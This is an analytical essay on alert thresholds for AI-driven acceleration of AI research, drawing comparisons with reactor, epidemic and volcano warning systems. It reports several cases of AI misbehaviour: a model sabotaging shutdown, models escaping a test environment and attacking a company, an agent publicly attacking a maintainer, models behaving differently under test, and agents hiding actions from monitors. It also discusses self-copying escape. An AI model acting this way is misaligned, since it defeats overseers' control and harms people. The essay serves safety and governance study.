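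In Burtsev's model, the time needed to build and introduce a successor limits how fast small gains can grow, much as delayed neutrons slow the growth of power in a reactor. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a development cycle of six months, a small gain would take at least about ten months to double. A mandatory lag that stretched the cycle to nine months would raise that minimum to about 15 months. The lag would not bring the reproduction number below 1, but it would give people more time.

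### Limits from computing power, experiments and data

Ege Erdil, co-founder of an AI training company, argued in 2025 that automating research would not be enough to bring enormous progress, because AI also needs chips and energy. Davidson called limited computing power the strongest objection to an explosion driven by software alone, according to Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. A million automated researchers would still have to share the chips available for such work. Some better algorithms also help only in larger models, so a shortage of chips for training could hold back progress even if AI kept finding better methods.

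*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that no amount of intelligence can remove the time needed to investigate the world. This is a good argument against the claim it addresses, that AI could reach superintelligence within weeks. It is weaker against the possibility of a threefold speed-up, because a company could waste fewer experiments by choosing them better, even if each took as long as before.

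Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the need for real-world data to be a major limit. A model that reasons well may still fail if it lacks facts that someone has to go out and collect. Davidson replies that AI companies themselves produce much of the data needed for AI research, including records of how their staff do that research. His reply applies better to AI research than to medicine or robotics. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think AI's progress at improving algorithms could speed up without equally fast progress at work whose results are harder to check.

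They also describe *growth spurts*, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45 percent. Reducing its computing use to zero cuts the total by 50 percent, and then progress stops. The pace could rise sharply during the first improvement and fall back soon afterwards.

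*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, considers the possibility that the fast progress of 2024–25 was temporary because developers were rapidly expanding a kind of training that they could not keep expanding for long. According to IFP, Epoch's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, but that alone does not mean progress was slowing. Political resistance could also slow the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

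In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### The same alert on a plateau

Suppose AI can speed up everything in research except the experiments, which take 40 percent of the original time. However good AI becomes, s can never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. The alert goes off at 2, correctly, and the pace never reaches 3. If a pace of 3 really is where the danger begins, the alert was a false alarm. The outcome depends on the part that AI cannot speed up:

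- Above one half, the alert never goes off.
- Between one third and one half, it goes off and the danger point never comes.
- Below one third, the pace can pass 3.

Experts and skilled forecasters once thought such a speed-up unlikely. In a 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, so their figures are probably too low for a company that has already reached the alert.

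A reading of 2 doesn't show whether s will stop at 2.5 or reach 5. Waiting to find out uses up the lead time, and if the developer pauses, nobody learns how the pace would have changed. Facts about the loop itself would help more, such as how long each development cycle takes and how much more research a company gets done with each better model. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. They found no data on the share that goes to running AI for research.

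Until such figures exist, a developer can at least choose a response that does less harm if the alarm is false. IFP suggests that, once AI research crosses a threshold, companies move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to new uses of existing models. If it turned out that the pace of research had levelled off, the company would have lost some progress at the frontier but still have the safety research and the new products.

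## What the older alert systems rely on that AI research lacks

A company can start moving chips to safety work soon after an alert, but the alert helps only if the threshold was set at the right level, the measurement was accurate and competitors do not use the delay to get ahead. Reactor operators largely meet the six conditions in the table, at least for accidents that the control rods can stop in time. Health agencies and volcano observatories meet some of the conditions, while AI developers meet none of them fully.

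| Condition | Reactors | Epidemics | Volcanoes | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A danger point known from physics or past events | Yes | Roughly, from earlier epidemics | Only at some volcanoes | No |
| Enough past cases to estimate error rates | Yes | Few pandemics | Yes worldwide, but few or none at many volcanoes | No |
| An instrument the hazard cannot influence | Yes, apart from physical effects such as heat | Yes | Yes, apart from physical damage | No |
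| A threshold that someone other than the operator sets or checks | Yes | Yes, but countries report their own outbreaks | Yes | Rarely |
| A prepared action known to work | Yes, for all but the fastest surges | For some diseases | Evacuation, if there is time | Partly |
| A cost of stopping that rivals cannot exploit | Mostly | No | Mostly | No |

### Where the danger begins

Engineers can calculate how much pressure a steel vessel should withstand and test samples of the steel, so Salem's safety limit of 2,735 psig has a physical basis. Volcanologists often have much less evidence, and at some Japanese volcanoes the criteria rest only on the most abnormal reading on record. Davidson's danger point for AI research, a speed-up factor of three, is more like those criteria than Salem's limit. He chose it by judgement, and there is no similar case that could provide a better figure.

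One way to find a danger point is to start from the harm and work backwards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for cyberattacks, using the formula

expected harm = number of attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If AI doubled the attempts and tripled the chance of success, the expected harm would rise to $1.2 billion, and AI would account for $1 billion of it. California's law on advanced AI counts damage of more than $1 billion as a catastrophe, but only if it comes from a single incident. A regulator could also define a danger point as an amount of damage and then ask which test scores correspond to it.

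Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber figures as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. They don't attempt the calculation for automated AI research because it could make several other dangers worse rather than cause one particular harm. As a result, nobody knows what to enter for the number of attempts or the harm per success.

They propose a common threshold based on pace instead. An auditor would measure AI progress, establish its normal trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. An advantage is that this covers the language all three leading developers already use. But a break in the trend shows only that something has changed, not how close the danger is. It can also take a long time to confirm, as Anthropic's change of slope did.

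*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* uses a capability as the danger point, treating the moment when AI agents have strong autonomous research and engineering abilities as a natural deadline for having safeguards ready. An alert would have to come well before that deadline, and "strong" is hard to turn into a test score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls intolerable-risk thresholds an emerging area of research and describes the companies' own frameworks as industry-led attempts.

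### Loss-of-control levels

An alert scale can also be based on how AI systems behave, regardless of the pace of research. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose one in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. They use *loss of control* to mean that operators can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. They list seven warning behaviours, including deceiving people, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. They modelled the scale on other alert systems, including Britain's terrorism threat levels and WHO's pandemic phases.

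| Level | What observers have seen | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No warning behaviour in research, testing or use | No |
| 1 | Warning behaviour only in research or controlled tests | No |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour | No |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use, two or more behaviours in one system, or behaviours becoming more frequent or sophisticated | No |
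| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms | Harm is among the first set of criteria but not the second |
| 5 | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and harm at scale; or a system pursuing misaligned goals, with effects spreading through connected systems | Yes, in practice |

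Measurable harm first appears at level 4, so acting before harm occurs means using levels 1 to 3. Level 1 may be too sensitive for this, because researchers have already produced all seven behaviours in experiments. In one set of 100 trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times. At levels 2 and 3, most of the evidence would come from systems already in use.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it after detection. Their scale includes a danger point, beyond which nobody can restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. The institute left specific actions for each level to later publications, so a government that declared level 3 would still have to decide what to do.

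The criteria can also support very different levels for the same event. OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of an internal test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. An official could choose level 1 because this happened during internal training and testing, or level 4 because the models defeated safety mechanisms and broke into a real company. The institute takes no position on the current level.

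Even a well-defined scale of this kind would not replace a threshold for the pace of research. If a company's AI behaved well while tripling the pace of progress, the scale could stay at level 1.

### Enough past cases to count errors

Winson and colleagues used 194 eruptions to calculate how often observatories missed one. Reactor engineers have hundreds of scrams and far more instrument tests. Pandemics are rarer, so WHO has had little chance to learn how often its alarms are wrong. Volcanologists have the same problem with a volcano that last erupted centuries ago, although they can compare it with others.

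METR measured a pace of AI research close to twice normal at one company, but nobody has watched a company pass an alert threshold and then either reach the danger point or level off below it. As a result, no one can calculate what share of alerts would be false or what share of dangerous accelerations a threshold would miss.

Incidents with existing AI systems are more plentiful. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote rules for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. An assessor asks a series of questions:

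- Was AI a cause, and is the incident within the rules' scope?
- Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the model), or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed.
- Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that they should count as a group?
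- How severe is the harm, will it cross borders, and can anyone reverse it?
- If serious harm was narrowly avoided, did the incident expose a weakness that other systems share?

Five of the cases qualified for escalation under the rules, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Two led to a lower-level alert, one of them after an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which AI involvement was unconfirmed.

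Two of the escalated cases show why grouping is important. At the peak, users of the Grok chatbot were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of real people an hour. OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single image or conversation would have passed the severity threshold, but the assessors treated each case as one large incident and escalated both. This took some judgement, because neither case reached the required level 4 in any single category of harm on the paper's own numerical scale.

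These ten cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate. The researchers wrote the rules, chose the incidents and judged the answers, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently. Even if the ten had been a random sample and every answer had been correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. With 194 correct answers, the limit would be 1.5 percent. None of the ten cases involved a speed-up in AI research.

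### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea of immediate escalation from the rule that countries must always report certain diseases to WHO. Existing AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a reportable safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The law's one clear exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The EU's AI Act also defines serious incidents by actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights.

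According to the paper, three conditions together would justify escalation before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage. Automated AI research may well leave little time, and outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies. But experts dispute how likely severe harm is, so the case for an automatic alarm is weaker than it is for the theft of a model that can help build a weapon.

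Smallpox is also a better trigger than "loss of developer control", because a laboratory can confirm a case. A rule based on loss of control would need a definition that separates an agent that ignores an instruction for ten seconds from one that copies itself to a foreign server, since both have, in a sense, escaped control.

For harms that never fully stop, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could do the same with cases of agents going beyond their instructions, and act when the monthly rate rose well above normal. But first it would need an agreed definition of a case and enough data to establish the normal rate. Too few incidents have been recorded for that, and the companies hold most of the evidence and have the least incentive to report it. Since July 2026, OpenAI has informed more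 than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Pooling such records across developers would provide a far better baseline than public incident databases can.

### Instruments that the hazard can influence

Steam and magma do not change their behaviour when someone measures them, so engineers can allow for instrument problems, such as the heat of an accident distorting a pressure sensor's reading or an eruption destroying a seismometer. AI models, however, may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

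The main substitute is to watch the models during ordinary work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that their working group expects fixed tests to be inadequate for the next generation of systems and wants continuous monitoring after release. Such monitoring makes it harder for a model to detect when its behaviour is being evaluated. It also takes much more computing power than an occasional test. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

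Monitors can fail too. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

### Outside checks on the threshold

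A reactor's owner calculates the trip setpoints, but the NRC approves the method and can order the plant to shut down. Volcano observatories don't earn money from the tourists who visit the crater. WHO declares international emergencies itself, although it depends on governments to report outbreaks.

AI companies set their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether they have crossed one. Anterola and colleagues describe the thresholds as ad hoc, with little justification, and note that companies often rely on tests that outsiders cannot check. They cite METR's 2025 comparison of twelve safety policies, in which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had some way of holding the company accountable, but most of these mechanisms rely on the company's own staff.

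Precise wording does not solve this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had defined a dramatic acceleration quite precisely in numbers but had not said how it would measure one. A reactor licence that set a pressure limit but required no pressure gauge would have the same fault. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that the paper assessed.

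The gap is wider in emergencies. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that detection depends mainly on developers, with limited checks by independent evaluators.

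A shared minimum threshold, as Anterola and colleagues propose, would help. Every company would use the same measurement procedure, so auditors could compare results and no company could gain an advantage by choosing a vaguer trigger than its rivals. Any company could still set a stricter threshold for itself. However, the minimum would be enforceable only if there were a body with the power to audit and punish companies.

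IFP wants the US government to build part of such a body. It recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside AI companies. The office would also write guidelines that include risk thresholds. Three bills in Congress would improve what the government knows:

- The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those that involve internal use.
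- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers.

Even if Congress passed all three, the government would receive information but might not be able to stop anything. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in.

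### An action that is ready and known to work

Operators test reactor control rods, which have stopped chain reactions many thousands of times. Evacuations have saved lives at Pinatubo and other volcanoes. WHO, however, had no chance to try its plan to contain the 2009 influenza virus at the source.

AI developers have begun to plan some responses in advance. When one of OpenAI's monitors flags a problem, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is false. If they can't be sure, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. It resembles the NRC's 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency, but it also specifies what happens when the evidence is unclear. Pausing by default suits a fast hazard because the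 team doesn't have to agree on what the evidence shows before it acts.

OpenAI's pauses after the July break-in were larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the first pause as a two-week halt to one kind of training for models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

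These pauses show that a developer can stop training and start again. But they were responses to security failures, and smaller training runs and other research continued during the August pause. Nobody has yet used a pause to slow AI research from twice its normal pace, so the effect of a pause on that hazard is unknown. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

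### Steps modelled on bank regulation

Regulators lose time if they have to invent a response during a crisis. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes agreeing on the steps in advance, modelled on Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies would have to apply stronger controls as their internal systems became more powerful, more autonomous or less well tested, just as banks must hold more capital when their assets are riskier.

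Company staff and outside researchers would send reports of dangerous abilities or security failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists with a prepared plan, which might include isolating a network or withdrawing access. Three measures would set the normal level of control. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

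computing power used for training × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest value in the industry. If a model used 100 units of computing power and scored 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, the product would be 8. Connecting the model to many more systems might raise its reach to 0.5 and the product to 40, which would trigger stricter controls.

Another measure is the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour of sending it questions from outside. The third is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

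Controls would also tighten across the industry whenever AI abilities advanced unusually fast and relax when progress slowed. An index of that pace would prompt the coordinator to act or explain publicly why it had not. This part of the proposal is the most relevant to automated AI research, because faster progress would itself trigger more protection.

The damage formula suits that purpose badly. The most autonomous system always scores 1, so if every company's AI became twice as autonomous, the leading model's result would not change. Mehta adds test results and other trends to the index, which should capture some of that increase. Reach is also hard to judge for a model that only designs its successor, because it may have few connections of its own but influence everything the next model does.

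Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. AI ability has no balance sheet to audit, and no market constantly reprices a company's risk. AI progress changes over weeks or months, while credit booms last years. A central bank can lend to failing banks, but no one can provide an equivalent rescue if a misaligned system spreads. Companies might also learn to lower their scores without lowering the danger. Banks did this with their own risk models, and regulators now require the results to be at least 72.5 percent of the standard calculation.

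He considers the objection that precise-looking ratios could give false assurance, and replies that they would first have to be calibrated and tested in trial exercises. Nobody has run those exercises. He proposes starting with a voluntary pilot because neither of the US agencies he has in mind can require companies to report AI incidents.

### A pause that rivals can use

If a power plant shuts down automatically, a competitor may sell a little more electricity that week, but the plant can usually regain its old position. Villagers who evacuate from a volcano do not lose their land to neighbors who stayed. International health lacks this protection against losing ground to rivals, because a country that reports an outbreak may lose trade to one that does not.

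The direct cost of an AI pause may be modest. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "incurred great cost" in improving its safeguards. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation of the July attack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million, about as much as a few average forced outages at a reactor.

A lost competitive position is harder to recover. IFP estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. If every American company paused while Chinese developers kept going, a two-week pause would use up about 6 percent of that lead and a six-month pause three quarters of it. A company that paused alone could fall behind other American developers much sooner.

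IFP's plan to move resources to safer work once research crosses a threshold is a form of *conditional pacing*, which could reduce this cost. Government and industry would agree in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them, and progress could still be much faster than it is today. IFP offers several possible thresholds as illustrations:

- an unusually rapid rise in a model's abilities over successive versions;
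- an AI-designed method that efficiently breaks a widely used form of encryption;
- a biological weapon that AI helped design and that someone could make with limited equipment;
- harm above a certain level from one or more incidents with misaligned AI.

The pace threshold could work as an early alert. The last example would trigger only after people had been hurt, unless the level of harm was set very low. IFP does not propose any of these as an actual threshold or argue that today's automation justifies acting on one. It sees most of the value in companies and officials planning their responses together.

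The plan would still give each participant a reason to cheat, since a company or country that secretly kept going would gain on those that complied. IFP thinks domestic law could probably enforce limits within the United States today. An agreement with China would need better ways to check what each side's chips are doing. Meters could record a data centre's electricity use, which tends to be higher and more sharply peaked when chips are training a model than when they are answering users. Inspectors could also rerun a small random sample of the work. If they reran 1 percent of all jobs and could always recognise a forbidden one, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching someone who ran 100 forbidden jobs and a 95 percent chance of catching someone who ran 300.

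These methods are at an early stage. A company might disguise training as ordinary use, and sampling does not cover undeclared data centres. IFP cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people working on the problem worldwide.

### Training can be stopped, eruptions cannot

A defender of AI thresholds can reply that these missing conditions are less serious than they look. Volcanologists cannot stop magma, so they must predict the eruption and move everyone in time. AI developers create their own hazard, and a company can halt a training run whenever it chooses, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. The hazard also depends on large numbers of chips, kept in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity and that governments can locate.

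This reply is strong because a pause acts on the source of the danger, as a reactor's control rods do and an evacuation does not. A pause is also reversible, so a company that stopped too early could resume within weeks. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution with small downsides is worth taking even when the probability of harm is low. If pausing had small downsides, developers could set the alert far below any plausible danger point and would not need to know exactly where that point was.

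Anyone who pauses risks falling behind unless rivals pause too, and chips are easier to see than the work they do. The same data centre can train a new model, serve customers or run thousands of small research experiments. Even if large training runs stopped, finished models could still be used to search for better algorithms. Training may also become harder to detect as it requires fewer chips. IFP estimates that training is becoming at least ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train this year would take 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after.

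The ability to stop a model also depends on where it is running. After the July attack, OpenAI could deactivate the model because it was still on the company's own servers. IFP warns that future models might copy themselves to rented machines and operate for weeks or months, with no single organisation able to shut them down.
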